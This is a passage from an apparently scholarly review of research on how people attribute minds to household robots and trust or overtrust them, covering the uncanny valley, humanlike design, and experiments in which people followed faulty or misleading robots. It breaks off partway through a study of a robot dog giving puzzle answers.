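Suppose a home robot stops outside the bathroom every evening because shiny tiles confuse its cameras. An owner who knows this needs no other explanation, but one who is unaware of it might decide that the robot dislikes the bathroom. According to the theory, she is more likely to do so if the robot has a human shape, if she badly needs it to fetch the laundry from there, or if she has had nobody to talk to all week.

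Crowell and colleagues designed their experiment to test the part about knowledge of humans. At face value, the results count against it, but they are better treated as inconclusive because of the problem with the rankings and because participants may have been describing the operator. To support the part about the wish to predict, Crowell and colleagues cite a study in which people watched a video of two dogs and attributed more humanlike qualities to the less predictable one. That finding may not apply to robots, because most people already believe that dogs have some sort of mind, whereas the owner of an unpredictable robot might think it was wilful or might just think it was broken.

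Loneliness matters most for home robots, since companies advertise them partly as companions. *Creating Social Connection Through Inferential Reproduction* (Epley, Akalis and colleagues, 2008) reported that lonely people anthropomorphised gadgets and animals more, and that making people feel lonely had a similar effect. *Reminders of Social Connection Can Attenuate Anthropomorphism* found the link with loneliness again among 178 participants, and also found that reminding people of a close, supportive relationship made them anthropomorphise less.

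A larger replication of the 2008 study did not support the link between chronic loneliness and anthropomorphism. *Insufficient evidence of a positive association between chronic loneliness and anthropomorphism* (Xiao, Elsherif and colleagues, 2024) was a Registered Report, meaning that reviewers assessed the plan before the researchers collected data. In their *Reply to PCIRR S2 decision letter #750*, the researchers explained that the measure had worked badly, with many answers at the bottom of the scale and only weak correlations among the items. If nearly everyone denies that an alarm clock has a will of its own, loneliness can explain little of the variation because there is so little of it. An effect with a talking robot is therefore still possible, but there is much less reason to assume one.

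Among 217 adults in *Differential relationships between autistic traits and anthropomorphic tendencies*, lonelier people reported more anthropomorphism in their present lives. A rise of one standard deviation in loneliness went with a rise of 0.21 standard deviations in anthropomorphism. But people with more social ties also anthropomorphised more overall (0.29), the opposite of what the theory implies. People with more autistic traits also anthropomorphised more, whether or not they were lonely.

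Older participants in that study anthropomorphised slightly less than younger ones (−0.16). This may reflect when people grew up, since the researchers compared people of different ages and did not follow anyone over time. Even so, it does not support the idea that someone like the 78-year-old woman with the pill box sees more mind in a robot because of her age. If she does, her particular habits or circumstances are the more likely reason. Sex also seems to matter little, as male and female students in Crowell and colleagues' experiment described the robots similarly.

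Dolan reports that, in the sorting task with robot eyes, missing eyes weakened the link between robots and emotional experience most among people with a strong interest in new technology. The researchers suggest that these enthusiasts already expect modern robots to have some capacity to feel, and that a face without eyes conflicts with that expectation.

### The uncanny valley

In 1970 the roboticist Masahiro Mori suggested that people like robots more the more human they look, until a robot looks almost but not quite human. At that point people find it eerie and like it much less, and they warm to it again only when it is practically indistinguishable from a person. Researchers call this dip the uncanny valley.

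Schein and Gray, in *The eyes are the window to the uncanny valley*, propose that humanlike robots seem eerie because of the mind people perceive in them, rather than because of the face itself. People expect an adult to have both agency and experience, an animal or a child to have experience, and a robot to have only agency. On this account, a robot that plans a route through the kitchen fits expectations, but one that appears hurt when its owner shouts at it unsettles people because it seems to feel.

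Other evidence supports the claim about expectations. In Martini and colleagues' follow-up, the mechanical robot scored 2.71 out of 7 for cognitive skills but only 1.61 for emotions, a pattern similar to Kismet's ratings. The claim that breaking these expectations causes eeriness is harder to establish. Schein and Gray cite a finding that blends of real and artificial faces looked uncanny when their eyes were abnormal, and they interpret such eyes as a sign of a strange mind. But abnormal eyes might also suggest illness or injury, and people could recoil from them without considering any feelings behind the face.

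*Mind reading machines* reports two experiments, with 335 and 536 participants, that complicate the proposal further. People read short descriptions of robots that could detect either a person's thoughts or emotions, and found the thought-detecting robots eerier. This does not refute Schein and Gray, because detecting an emotion is different from having one. But it shows that a robot can be unsettling because of what it might find out, even with no suggestion that it feels anything. That may be the more relevant worry with a household robot that has cameras.

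If perceived experience does make robots eerie, humanlike features that a manufacturer adds to make a robot seem more capable may also make it unsettling. Hietanen and colleagues found that eyes raised ratings of both agency and experience, so a face meant to look attentive may also make the robot seem able to suffer. An owner who finds this eerie might leave the robot switched off despite seeing a great deal of mind in it.

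### Automatic and considered attribution

Researchers disagree about whether people see minds in machines automatically or only after some thought. Phillips and de Visser describe anthropomorphism as a default way of making sense of the world, which knowledge and experience can restrain. Levin and colleagues hold nearly the opposite view. According to the summary in *A Theory of Social Agency for Human-Robot Interaction*, they argue that people's first impulse is to distinguish sharply between humans and machines, and that they begin to equate the two only after more thought, for example when a robot does something unexpected.

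The sorting task results favour the view that attribution is automatic, as does the brain-imaging study, in which the effect of human-likeness did not depend on how the counterpart behaved. Ullrich and colleagues' thought experiment fits Levin's view better, because participants kept using the category "robot" however many human parts they had added. However, these methods measure different things, and a person can make a fast association while firmly believing that the machine has no mind.

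Macrine (2026) argues in *The Embodied Hijack* that knowing a machine is artificial only partly reduces people's tendency to see a mind in it. For almost all of human history, anything that conversed fluently and responded to what people did was a living creature with a body to look after. Macrine proposes that people therefore respond to these signals as evidence of an agent, even when they know a machine is producing them. The strength of the response should then depend on how fully the machine reproduces the signals, not on what its user believes about it. Macrine does not test this hypothesis, which is mainly about chatbots.

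An earlier experiment with children comes close to testing this. In *Transparency about a Robot's Lack of Human Psychological Capacities* (2020), van Straten, Peter and colleagues had 144 Dutch children aged 8 and 9 spend about twelve minutes with a NAO robot, which played a guessing game, told a story and danced. An experimenter interrupted fourteen times. For half the children, she explained that the robot lacked some human capacity, for example that it could only say what was already in its computer. For the others, she talked about unrelated things, such as the creatures in fairy tales. The robot said exactly the same things to both groups.

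| Rating from 1 to 5 | Unrelated remarks | Told what the robot lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Humanlike mental capacities | 3.53 | 1.60 |
| The robot is alive | 2.95 | 1.79 |
| It feels like being with another person | 3.78 | 3.46 |
| Trust | 4.33 | 3.89 |
| Closeness (difference not significant) | 3.89 | 3.75 |

The explanations greatly reduced the mental capacities that children attributed to the robot. Van Straten and colleagues point out that the questions closely matched the explanations, so some of that drop is probably children repeating what an adult had just told them. When the children placed the robot on a nine-point scale from human to machine, the average moved only one point towards the machine.

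The sense of being with another person declined much less than the explicit ratings of mind, and closeness did not measurably change. Beliefs weakened while the social response mostly persisted, roughly as Macrine's hypothesis would suggest. But trust fell, which suggests that what people know about a machine can affect more than how they rate its mind.

In three earlier studies, researchers let children control a robot, showed them how someone programmed it, or introduced it as a machine. This made little or no difference to children's views of the robot. Van Straten and colleagues think this is because children see no contradiction in a robot being built by people and having a mind, so learning how it works gives them no reason to doubt its thoughts or feelings.

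Adults may reason similarly. If so, a leaflet about motors and language models would do little to change how the woman with the pill box sees her robot. It would be more useful to tell her that the robot cannot distinguish an open lid from a swallowed tablet. However, the children in van Straten and colleagues' experiment heard statements like this fourteen times in twelve minutes, from a person sitting next to them.

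## Humanlike appearance and trust in household robots

If a human shape makes people see more of a mind in a robot, they may also trust it more. *Physical anthropomorphism (but not gender presentation) influences trust in household robots* (Holbrook, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2025) is the closest test of this idea for home robots. The researchers asked people how much they would trust a household robot with objects such as clothes and valuables, information such as passwords and credit card numbers, and living beings such as pets and children.

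The first two experiments compared humanoid robots that presented as male, female or gender-neutral, and found no difference in trust. A third added a robot without a human shape. Participants were less willing to trust this robot with objects, information and living beings.

The reasons depended on what the robot would be looking after. A mediation analysis linked the lower trust to impressions that the robot was less intelligent and less likeable for objects and information, and less likeable and less alive for pets and children. The ratings followed a similar pattern in all three experiments. Participants who found a robot intelligent trusted it more with objects and information, but not with living beings.

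Intelligence in this sense is close to agency. Seeming alive is closer to experience, but the two differ, since few people think a tree feels anything even though it is alive. Both impressions may therefore raise trust, but for different jobs. Neither is good evidence of ability. A robot that seems alive, for example, is no more likely to notice that a toddler has put a coin in his mouth.

The pill box example falls between these categories because the robot gives information that the woman's health depends on. These results suggest that her trust will depend on how intelligent the robot seems if she thinks of it as keeping a record, but may depend more on how likeable and alive it seems if she thinks of it as looking after her.

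In a passage quoted in The Debrief's *Would You Trust a Robot with Your Secrets?*, the researchers reject the explanation that people distrust a nonhumanoid robot simply because they doubt its physical ability. Looking after a password takes no physical skill, yet participants still trusted the nonhumanoid less with information. This is a good argument against explaining the distrust by doubts about the robot's limbs. But crude mechanical limbs might also make people suspect that its software is outdated, which would be a reason not to give it a password even for someone who never thinks about whether it has a mind.

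There was also only one nonhumanoid design, so participants may have disliked that particular robot rather than nonhuman shapes in general. For an earlier thesis, *The Impact of Anthropomorphism on Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2021), Holbrook's co-author Krishnamurthy showed people videos of robots that introduced themselves as household caretakers. Human-likeness affected trust mainly at extreme levels. If that is right, trust may depend on whether a household robot is a humanoid or a machine on wheels, but probably not on which humanoid it is.

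All these participants judged robots that the researchers showed them, not robots they lived with. The main problem is that they risked nothing by saying they would leave a child with a robot. Showing the robots on a screen may be a lesser problem, since in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* a robot swayed people equally whether it was in the room or on a screen.

### Humanoids and special-purpose machines

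A human shape seems to be less of an advantage when the alternative is a machine built for the job. Radka, Layne and Cakmak, in *Attitudes towards Humanoid Robots for In-Home Assistance*, surveyed 76 people in the United States and Britain in two studies at the University of Washington. They used AI to make pictures of a humanoid helping older people with eight tasks, and of a special-purpose machine for each task. Some of these machines resembled existing products, such as a stairlift and a robot vacuum cleaner, while others were speculative. In the first study, 40 people chose which robot they would rather have at home:

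| Task | Humanoid | Special-purpose | Either | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eating | 17 | 13 | 8 | 2 |
| Dressing | 22 | 13 | 2 | 3 |
| Medication | 13 | 23 | 4 | 0 |
| Getting around | 9 | 27 | 3 | 1 |
| Stairs | 10 | 28 | 2 | 0 |
| Cooking | 17 | 9 | 11 | 3 |
| Vacuuming | 8 | 25 | 5 | 2 |
| Laundry | 16 | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| Overall | 15 | 18 | 7 | 0 |

The overall result is close and could easily have gone the other way with a sample of 40 people. The differences between tasks are clearer. Participants preferred special-purpose machines by the widest margins in the four tasks where those machines were least speculative, so people may have been choosing a familiar product rather than rejecting a human shape. For medication, 23 people preferred the special-purpose device and 13 preferred the humanoid.

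In the second study, 36 other people rated every robot at every task. They felt significantly safer with the special-purpose machine for medication, getting around, stairs, vacuuming and laundry, and they did not consider the humanoid safer or more reliable for any task. Even so, they rated most of the humanoids fairly safe and reliable. The researchers had told them to assume that all the robots had passed extensive tests and had approval from the US Food and Drug Administration. Several participants said they trusted the robot for this reason, but buyers of a real humanoid would have no such assurance.

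Holbrook and colleagues' nonhumanoid robot was a general household helper with mechanical limbs, and people had to judge its abilities mostly from its appearance. A stairlift's function, by contrast, is obvious. A human shape may therefore raise trust mainly when people have no better sign of what a machine can do.

The two sets of results also differ on privacy, but they can both be true, since a person can expect a robot to keep her credit card number safe and still not want it facing her while she dresses. Holbrook and colleagues' participants trusted humanoids more with private information, while those in the Washington study worried more about their privacy when a humanoid helped with dressing, medication or stairs. One participant in the Washington study compared the humanoid's blank black face to a security camera.

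Radka and colleagues also asked six people with disabilities on a panel at a 2025 robotics conference whether they would like a humanoid to help them with everyday tasks. All six said no. Six people are too few to represent disabled people in general, but these panellists already used robots for assistance at home, whereas most survey participants had to imagine needing help.

### Human-likeness and trust across many studies

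Meta-analyses generally find that humanlike design raises trust. In 2021, Roesler, Manzey and Onnasch pooled 78 studies of robots with about 6,000 participants. According to *Talking body*, they found medium-sized positive effects on people's overall responses to robots and on perceived trust. A second meta-analysis, covering robots, chatbots and other AI in customer service, combined 108 samples with about 11,000 people and also found a positive effect on trust.

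By a common convention, a medium effect is about half a standard deviation. With an effect of that size, about 69% of people who saw the more humanlike robot would trust it more than the average person who saw the less humanlike one, compared with 50% if there were no effect. This difference is noticeable across a large group of customers, but it leaves most of the variation in trust between individuals unexplained.

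Older research found smaller effects. *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration* (Carter, Loft and Visser, 2023) describes a meta-analysis by Yee and colleagues of 25 studies from 1996 to 2005, comparing computer systems with and without humanlike faces. Having a face explained about 2% of the variation both in what people said about the system and in how they behaved with it. For comparison, a difference of half a standard deviation would explain about 6%. Making the face more realistic explained 1% of the variation in what people said and made no difference to their behaviour. Yee and colleagues suspected that even these small effects might come largely from participants trying to please the researchers.

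Carter and colleagues concluded from this and later research that the effect is inconsistent, often small and mostly limited to what people say. In one study, players of an investment game preferred machines with more realistic faces but did not entrust them with more money. Another study did find an effect on behaviour, but only among young participants, who trusted and relied on a medical app more when it included a photograph of a young woman doctor. Older participants responded equally to the app with and without the photograph, which is another reason not to assume that the woman with the pill box is especially susceptible to a friendly face.

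Natarajan and Gombolay provide stronger evidence that human-likeness affects behaviour. *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge* (2026) reports that their robot experiment found anthropomorphism to be one of the strongest predictors of both trust and compliance. Because compliance is a behaviour, the link extends beyond questionnaire answers, but it may not be causal.

Newer experiments are no more consistent. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a systematic review from September 2026, covers five studies of anthropomorphism with an average of 197 participants. Four were experiments, and several of these found no effect or an effect only under certain conditions. In one, describing the system as more human changed how readily people accepted its advice only after the researchers controlled for how competent it seemed. The fifth study surveyed people who already used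 a voice assistant. Those who found it more humanlike had more faith in its integrity, but this is only a correlation.

The mixed results are consistent with a positive average. A meta-analysis can include both replacing a mechanical arm with a humanoid and putting a face on a screen, which is a much smaller change. However, the average is a poor guide to the effect of a particular feature of a home robot, especially on behaviour.

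### From stated trust to the use of advice

Kulms and Kopp varied a computer agent's human-likeness and the quality of its advice. According to *Can Robots Earn Our Trust the Same Way Humans Do?* (Christoforakos, Gallucci and colleagues, 2021), people reported more trust in the more humanlike agent, but an agent's competence seemed to matter more for whether they acted on that trust.

Carter and colleagues tested a theory that could explain this difference. Their Human-Automation Trust Expectation Model (HATEM) defines trust as a person's confidence that she can predict when a machine will fail. A humanlike feature should therefore help people use a machine well only if it gives them information about the machine's errors, which a hesitant tone of voice might do but a face usually does not.

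In the experiment, 98 Australian undergraduates looked at 96 images of ships through a simulated submarine periscope. They had to identify each ship as a warship or a merchant vessel and choose its heading from eight directions. A program called SAM suggested an answer, which they could accept or replace with their own, and they then found out whether they were right. SAM was always right in clear weather, right half the time in haze and always wrong in fog. The researchers warned everyone that SAM was less reliable in poor visibility.

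On the screen, SAM looked either like a humanoid robot or like a camera lens modelled on HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. It spoke in one of three ways. The flat voice had no inflection, and the random voice rose and fell without any connection to SAM's accuracy. The informative voice rose, as it would in a question, on the part of the answer that was wrong. Participants who heard it also practised telling the two inflections apart. After excluding five people, the researchers had these averages:

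| Version of SAM | Stated trust | Telling right advice from wrong (d′) | Confidence in accepted advice (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera lens | 4.93 | 2.87 | 5.17 |
| Humanoid | 4.93 | 3.06 | 5.36 |
| Flat voice | 4.55 | 2.06 | 4.99 |
| Random inflection | 4.90 | 2.16 | 4.97 |
| Informative inflection | 5.39 | 4.54 | 5.79 |

The d′ score ("d-prime") is higher when people accept more of the right advice and less of the wrong advice, and zero when they accept both equally often. The humanoid image made no detectable difference to stated trust or d′. The results were about four times as likely if the image had no effect as if it had one, which is moderate evidence for the theory's prediction.

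The informative voice made participants much better at using SAM's advice. The random voice hardly helped, although participants rated it as more humanlike than the flat one. This is the experiment's best evidence that sounding human isn't enough. The size of the improvement with the informative voice is less impressive, because that voice marked every one of SAM's mistakes, which a real robot could do only if it already had the right answer. The robot with the pill box, for example, can't sound doubtful about an open lid if its software has classified the lid with high confidence as a swallowed tablet.

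The comparison of images also has a weakness, because participants in the main experiment rated the camera lens and the humanoid as equally humanlike. In a follow-up, 17 people who saw both images rated the humanoid as much more humanlike. Carter and colleagues think the ratings in the main experiment were equal because each participant saw only one image and had nothing to compare it with. But if the humanoid did not seem more human to the people using it, the experiment could hardly have detected an effect of seeming human. Both versions also had a man's name and voice, which may have drawn attention away from the picture.

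Another limitation is that d′ measures how well people distinguish right advice from wrong, not how much they rely on a machine. Suppose someone accepts 90% of right advice and 30% of wrong advice, for a d′ of about 1.8. If a friendly face leads her to accept 97% of right advice and 53% of wrong advice, her d′ is still about 1.8, although she now overrelies more. An unchanged d′ therefore doesn't rule out greater overreliance, the effect that matters most for home robots.

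The experiment shows that stated trust can be a poor measure of how well people use an assistant's advice. Participants who heard the informative voice were more than twice as good at telling right advice from wrong, as measured by d′, as those who heard the random voice, but the evidence that they also reported more trust was inconclusive. Participants who said they trusted SAM more were better at judging its advice only with the informative voice, which gave them some way to know when SAM was wrong. The correlation between stated trust and d′ was 0.57 in that group and −0.001 in the random-voice group.

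### Competence, warmth and a sense of mind

When people judge whether to trust one another, they consider both competence (ability) and warmth (good intentions). Christoforakos and colleagues tested whether the same is true of robots, using one-minute videos of the humanoid Pepper. In their first study, with 155 participants, Pepper guessed which of three shells hid a small object and was right in either three of four rounds or only one. The more humanlike version had a name, spoke and pointed, while the other had no name and showed its answers on a tablet.

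Willingness to rely on the robot's judgement was 3.03 out of 7 for the more competent robot and 2.10 for the less competent one. The name, voice and gestures made no significant difference to this willingness. They made Pepper seem slightly more competent, by 0.44 points on a seven-point scale, and each point of perceived competence went with 0.28 points more willingness to rely on it. Multiplying the two suggests that the humanlike features indirectly raised willingness by about 0.12 points, compared with 0.93 points for the robot's actual performance. Even the more competent robot scored below the midpoint of the scale, which seems reasonable after four rounds of a guessing game.

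In the second study, 157 people watched Pepper advise a player. The warm robot expressed sympathy when the player lost, gave good advice and cheered when the player won. The cold robot mocked the player, gave misleading advice and expressed pleasure when the advice misled them. Participants rated the warm robot as more trustworthy (3.37 out of 5, against 2.22) and were somewhat more willing to rely on it (3.40 out of 7, against 2.90). Again, the humanlike features made no significant difference. The result is strong evidence that people distrust a robot that works against them. It is only weak evidence that a friendly manner increases trust, because the warm robot also gave better advice.

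Christoforakos and colleagues acknowledge that they varied Pepper's human-likeness only a little, since its body stayed the same. In the first study, participants who found Pepper more humanlike tended to rate it as more trustworthy, with a correlation of 0.41. The correlation with willingness to rely on its judgement was only 0.14 and not significant, so someone can find a humanlike robot honest and good without wanting its help with a difficult decision.

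Banks, in *Mixed evidence of a Moral Mind Heuristic in Zero-History HRI*, examined whether people judge an unfamiliar robot's mind, morality and trustworthiness all at once. Under the proposed "moral mind heuristic", a mental shortcut, these judgements rise or fall together. If people use this shortcut, persuading them that a robot has a mind could also lead them to trust it, even if they have been told nothing about its reliability.

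Banks had 422 people read a statement that a robot either had or lacked a particular quality, such as authentic intelligence or trustworthiness, then watch a video of the humanoid Ray and rate whether it had a mind, could be moral, could feel pain and was trustworthy. All the ratings correlated positively with one another, with correlations between 0.17 and 0.51. Positive statements raised the ratings overall and negative ones lowered them. Which quality the statement mentioned made no significant difference.

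This is better evidence for the link between mind and trust than a survey would provide, because Banks assigned the statements at random. But a good general impression of the robot would produce the same pattern, since people who have just read something flattering about it may rate it more generously on everything, without concluding that it is trustworthy because it has a mind.

In a second online study, with 400 people, some participants first saw a magazine cover about good and decent robots. Those who then saw the robot Ray rated it an average of 2.99 out of 7 across the four qualities, compared with 2.83 among those who had first seen a fashion magazine. A woman who introduced herself in nearly the same words scored above 5, whichever magazine participants had seen.

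The pattern disappeared when 42 students met either Ray or the woman in person. None of the four judgements of the robot correlated significantly with another. Banks notes that the robot's hissing air-driven muscles and darting eyes unsettled people, and that many of the students came from technical courses. The small sample could explain the result equally well. If about 21 students met the robot, a correlation would need to reach about 0.43 to be significant, and several of the online correlations were weaker than that. The in-person results therefore don't show that mind attribution and trust are unrelated, but they don't support the idea that the two rise together either.

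First impressions may also matter less as owners get to know a robot. Carter and colleagues cite a study in which novices trusted robots more if they moved their heads like humans, but only until the novices understood what the robots could do. *What's on your mind?* (Ning, Centeio Jorge and colleagues, 2026) tracked trust over three conversations in less than an hour. It distinguished cognitive trust, the belief that a robot is competent and reliable, from affective trust, the belief that it cares.

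Ning and colleagues had forty participants, mostly students and recent graduates, each tell a robot called Navel about a personal concern, draw a card from a fortune-telling deck and discuss its possible meaning with Navel. For half of them, Navel was expressive and supportive, used their names and remembered earlier topics. For the others, it kept a neutral face, spoke formally and remembered nothing. The study changed the robot's manner rather than its body, and measured trust only by questionnaire.

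Affective trust rose from an average of 4.51 after the first conversation to 4.86 after the third, while cognitive trust did not change significantly. The supportive robot scored higher on affective trust (5.07, against 4.36), but its lead in cognitive trust was smaller and not statistically significant (4.63, against 4.30). The cards came in the same order for everyone, so affective trust may have risen because the third card prompted a better conversation than the first.

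If the increase is real, the woman with the pill box could come to feel that her robot cares about her without learning anything new about how well it tracks her tablets. How much this would affect her reliance on it is uncertain, because affective and cognitive trust correlated strongly even though they developed differently. The stability of cognitive trust is not very reassuring either, because a card reading has no correct answer, so participants never saw Navel make a clear mistake that could have changed their view of its competence.

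## When people follow a robot that is wrong

Researchers have studied how people respond to a household robot's mistakes by having robots fail in front of participants or give them bad instructions, then watching whether the participants did what the robot said.

### A faulty robot in a friend's house

For *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?* (2015), Salem, Lakatos and colleagues ran an experiment in a house that the University of Hertfordshire uses for robot research. Each of the 40 participants, aged 19 to 60, played a guest who had come to make lunch with a friend. The friend was still out, so the guest was alone with the friend's robot. According to a companion paper, *Towards Safe and Trustworthy Social Robots* (2015), the robot carried out one group's choices correctly and moved smoothly around the house. With the other group, it got a choice wrong and sometimes set off in the wrong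 direction.

The robot then made four odd requests. It asked the guest to throw away a pile of unopened letters, to pour orange juice into a plant, to pick up the friend's laptop and look up a recipe, and to log in to the friend's account with a password the robot supplied.

Participants rated the faulty robot as significantly less trustworthy, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how often they complied. More than half of the people in both groups did what the robot asked, according to *Effects of Faults, Experience, and Personality on Trust in a Robot Co-Worker* (Sarkar, Araiza-Illan and Eder, 2017). The nature of the request did make a significant difference, for example whether people could undo its effects.

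The experiment had so few participants that it could have missed a sizeable effect of the faults on compliance. If there were 20 people in each group, a drop from 18 complying to 13 would not have been statistically significant. The experiment is better evidence that many people will obey a robot they have just seen fail than that the failures make no difference to compliance.

Some of this compliance may also have been reasonable. A guest doesn't know what the friend has told the robot, and the letters could have been junk mail. Pouring orange juice on a plant is harder to justify.

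The experiment's closest measure of mind attribution was a rating of how humanlike the robot seemed. Sarkar and colleagues report that the faulty robot scored lower on this too. Trust and perceived human-likeness therefore both fell without a detectable fall in compliance, which is some evidence against the idea that they make people comply. But a robot can seem less humanlike because it moves clumsily, so the rating is a poor measure of how much agency or experience people saw in it.

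Faults don't always lower people's opinion of a robot. Salem and colleagues describe earlier work in which people found a humanoid robot more humanlike and likeable when some of its gestures were inappropriate. The World Economic Forum's *We find faulty robots more likeable. This is why* (2017) covers another study in which people liked a faulty robot significantly more than a flawless one, though liking a robot is different from trusting it. In Sarkar and colleagues' experiment, people assembled a toy racing car with Baxter, a two-armed factory robot with a screen for a head. In the faulty versions, Baxter failed to pick up a part, gave wrong instructions for the first steps, or did both. These faults made no significant difference to how humanlike, likeable, trustworthy or competent people found it.

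### The emergency guide robot

In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), Robinette, Li and colleagues tested whether people would follow an unreliable robot during what looked like a fire. Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes the experiment. A robot led each of 42 volunteers, most of them college students, to a conference room to fill in a survey and read a magazine article. With some volunteers, it first went into the wrong room and drove round in a circle twice. With several others, it stopped moving, and an experimenter told them it had broken down. A hidden researcher controlled the robot throughout.

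The researchers then filled the hallway outside with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, the robot pointed them towards an exit at the back of the building instead of the doorway they had come in through, which was marked with exit signs. Robinette said that all the volunteers followed the robot, however badly it had performed earlier. People questioned it only when it made obvious errors during the emergency itself, and even then some followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

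Heading for the back exit wasn't clearly a mistake. The exit was real, and the smoke was in the hallway the volunteers had entered through, so there could have been a good reason for a guide robot to send them the other way. The blocked room is much better evidence of overreliance because people could see that it was blocked.

The robot was not very humanlike, so a robot evidently doesn't need a humanoid body to lead people the wrong way. It was brightly coloured, with "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side, and during the emergency it had red lights and white "arms" that served as pointers. The institute's account doesn't mention a face or any conversation.

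That does not quite show that mind attribution is unnecessary, because people can see intentions even in a moving triangle. The account mentions no measure of mind attribution, so some volunteers may have thought the robot was trying to save them. Cases involving more ordinary machines are better evidence. Salem and colleagues compare their results to drivers who follow a satnav into danger, and cite a newspaper report that linked 300,000 car accidents in Britain to these devices. The figure may well be too high, but the behaviour is familiar. *The Development of Overtrust* (Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach, 2021) describes a driver in China who crashed his Tesla into a parked car because he had assumed the Tesla would recognise dangers and react. There is no sign that he thought it had a mind. People can therefore overrely on a machine without attributing a mind to it, although seeing a mind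 in it might make them overrely on it more.

### A robot that contradicts a person's memory

Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues (2025), in *Who Should I Believe?*, studied a disagreement much like the one over the pill box. They showed 176 people recruited online a video, filmed from the user's point of view, of a family healthcare robot called Furhat, a talking head with an animated face. In the video, the user comes home from a mindfulness session and asks the robot to record it. The robot does so, then says it is 4 p.m. and time for the user's medication. The user remembers the time as 5 p.m.

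The video had four versions. In the high-transparency versions, the robot answered the user's doubts with an explanation and its records of someone changing the schedule on an iPad through the family's shared account. In the low-transparency versions, it only stated the time. At each level of transparency, the robot was either businesslike or sociable, with a greeting, gestures, empathy and memories of earlier conversations. Participants then said what they would do in the user's place.

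Of the 176 people who answered, 113 chose the robot's time, 53 chose the time the user remembered, and 10 gave another answer. Among the 166 who picked one of the two times, 68% chose the robot's. The share was 63% with high transparency and 73% with low transparency, a difference that was not statistically significant. Wang and colleagues concluded that overtrust occurred at both levels of transparency. Sociability made no significant difference either (74% for the sociable robot, 62% for the businesslike one).

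Transparency did change how people explained the disagreement, and their explanations had a lot to do with what they chose:

| Most likely reason given | Low transparency | High transparency | Followed the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user made a mistake | 50% | 22% | 55 of 63 (87%) |
| Something was wrong with the robot | 20% | 19% | 16 of 35 (46%) |
| Someone else changed the information | 5% | 35% | 12 of 35 (34%) |
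| The clocks had changed | 13% | 6% | 10 of 16 (63%) |

When the robot gave no explanation, half the participants blamed the user's memory, and nearly all of those sided with the robot. An explanation led many to believe instead that someone had altered the schedule, and most people who believed this did not follow the robot. This shift probably affected decisions, but a study of this size would detect a true difference of 11 percentage points only about a third of the time, so transparency may well help more than the result suggests.

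Nearly half the people who thought the robot was at fault still took the medication when it told them to. Wang and colleagues never established which time was right, so what looks like the study's clearest case of overtrust may not be one. If a partner had updated the schedule after a call from the doctor, 4 p.m. would have been correct. The participants also had to rely on what a character in a video said, whereas the woman with the pill box has her own memory, however hazy, and can look in the box. The answer choices were two times, no medication or "other", so anyone who would have read the label had to choose "other".

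Participants rated their trust in the robot, but not how much mind they saw in it. Those who followed the robot rated its reliability and competence 4.68 out of 7, compared with 4.25 among those who relied on the user's memory, a difference that was not significant. A trust questionnaire would therefore have been little use for predicting who would take the tablet early.

### When errors cost a robot its influence

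Whether people follow a robot depends on what it does. In *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior*, Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues (2026) had 50 men talk face to face with the humanoid Pepper. According to Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes*, half met a Pepper that made eye contact, gestured, nodded and made small sounds of agreement. The other half heard the same words from a Pepper that did not move. A hidden operator followed a script in both cases.

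Each session had three rounds, each starting with four minutes of small talk. Participants then imagined being stranded on a desert island and picked the most useful of three items, and Pepper argued for one they had not picked. They also ranked five paintings, heard Pepper's criticism and could change their ranking. Pepper behaved well in the first two rounds, but in the third it interrupted, made irrelevant remarks, asked participants to repeat themselves and gave illogical reasons for its choices.

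The robot's influence on the men's decisions fell by more than half in the third round, and their stated trust dropped sharply with both the expressive and the motionless versions. *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary* (Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues, 2026) reports that errors reduced the robot's influence with or without expressiveness. In the expressive group, men who lost more trust also followed less advice. This link was weaker in the motionless group.

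The researchers also measured activity in the front of the brain and the hormone oxytocin in saliva. When the expressive robot made errors, activity rose in areas that people use to reason about others' intentions, and participants with more oxytocin trusted the robot less. Ayaz and colleagues suggest that people treated the expressive robot's errors as bad manners and the motionless robot's errors as malfunctions. The brain activity is the study's closest measure of mind attribution, but it is indirect, since the same areas could become active when someone is merely puzzled by an awkward conversation. The analysis connecting brain activity to oxytocin, trust and influence was exploratory.

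There are other reasons for caution. All the participants were young men. The errors came at the end of a session of about two and a half hours, when some participants may have lost interest in the paintings. But Topoglu and colleagues also ran checks with the order counterbalanced, and the results pointed weakly in the same direction. The tasks were also largely matters of taste, and participants were unlikely to lose anything by ignoring Pepper's view of a painting.

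For overreliance, though, the drop in influence is encouraging. Once Pepper's arguments stopped making sense, people acted on them less often, even when the robot was expressive and charming.

De Visser and colleagues reported nearly the opposite ten years earlier in *Almost Human* (2016). Their participants received advice from a computer, an avatar or a human, and the advice gradually became less reliable. Trust lasted longer when the adviser was more humanlike, especially when participants were less certain how good the advice was. De Visser is also an author of the Pepper study, so the conflicting results don't come from rival research groups.

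The kind of error may explain the difference. A humanlike manner could make people more forgiving when a robot gets a fact wrong but more annoyed when it interrupts or rambles, because they expect politeness from it that they wouldn't expect from a machine that never moves.

*Cognitive Trust in HRI* (Manor, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) provides some support for this. In the study, 80 students each took turns with a robot dog to search an outdoor area for cubes, whose symbols gave the key to a two-word code. A hidden operator again controlled the robot. The dog either found useful cubes or mostly failed to, and was either attentive or aloof. The attentive dog followed the student around, hopped about when they found a useful cube and hung its head when they didn't, while the aloof one waited at a distance.

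The students then solved nine visual puzzles, each with four possible answers. The dog stood next to its answer before the student chose. The researchers had warned everyone that the dog was still learning. It got the first three puzzles right, but was wrong on five of the harder ones.

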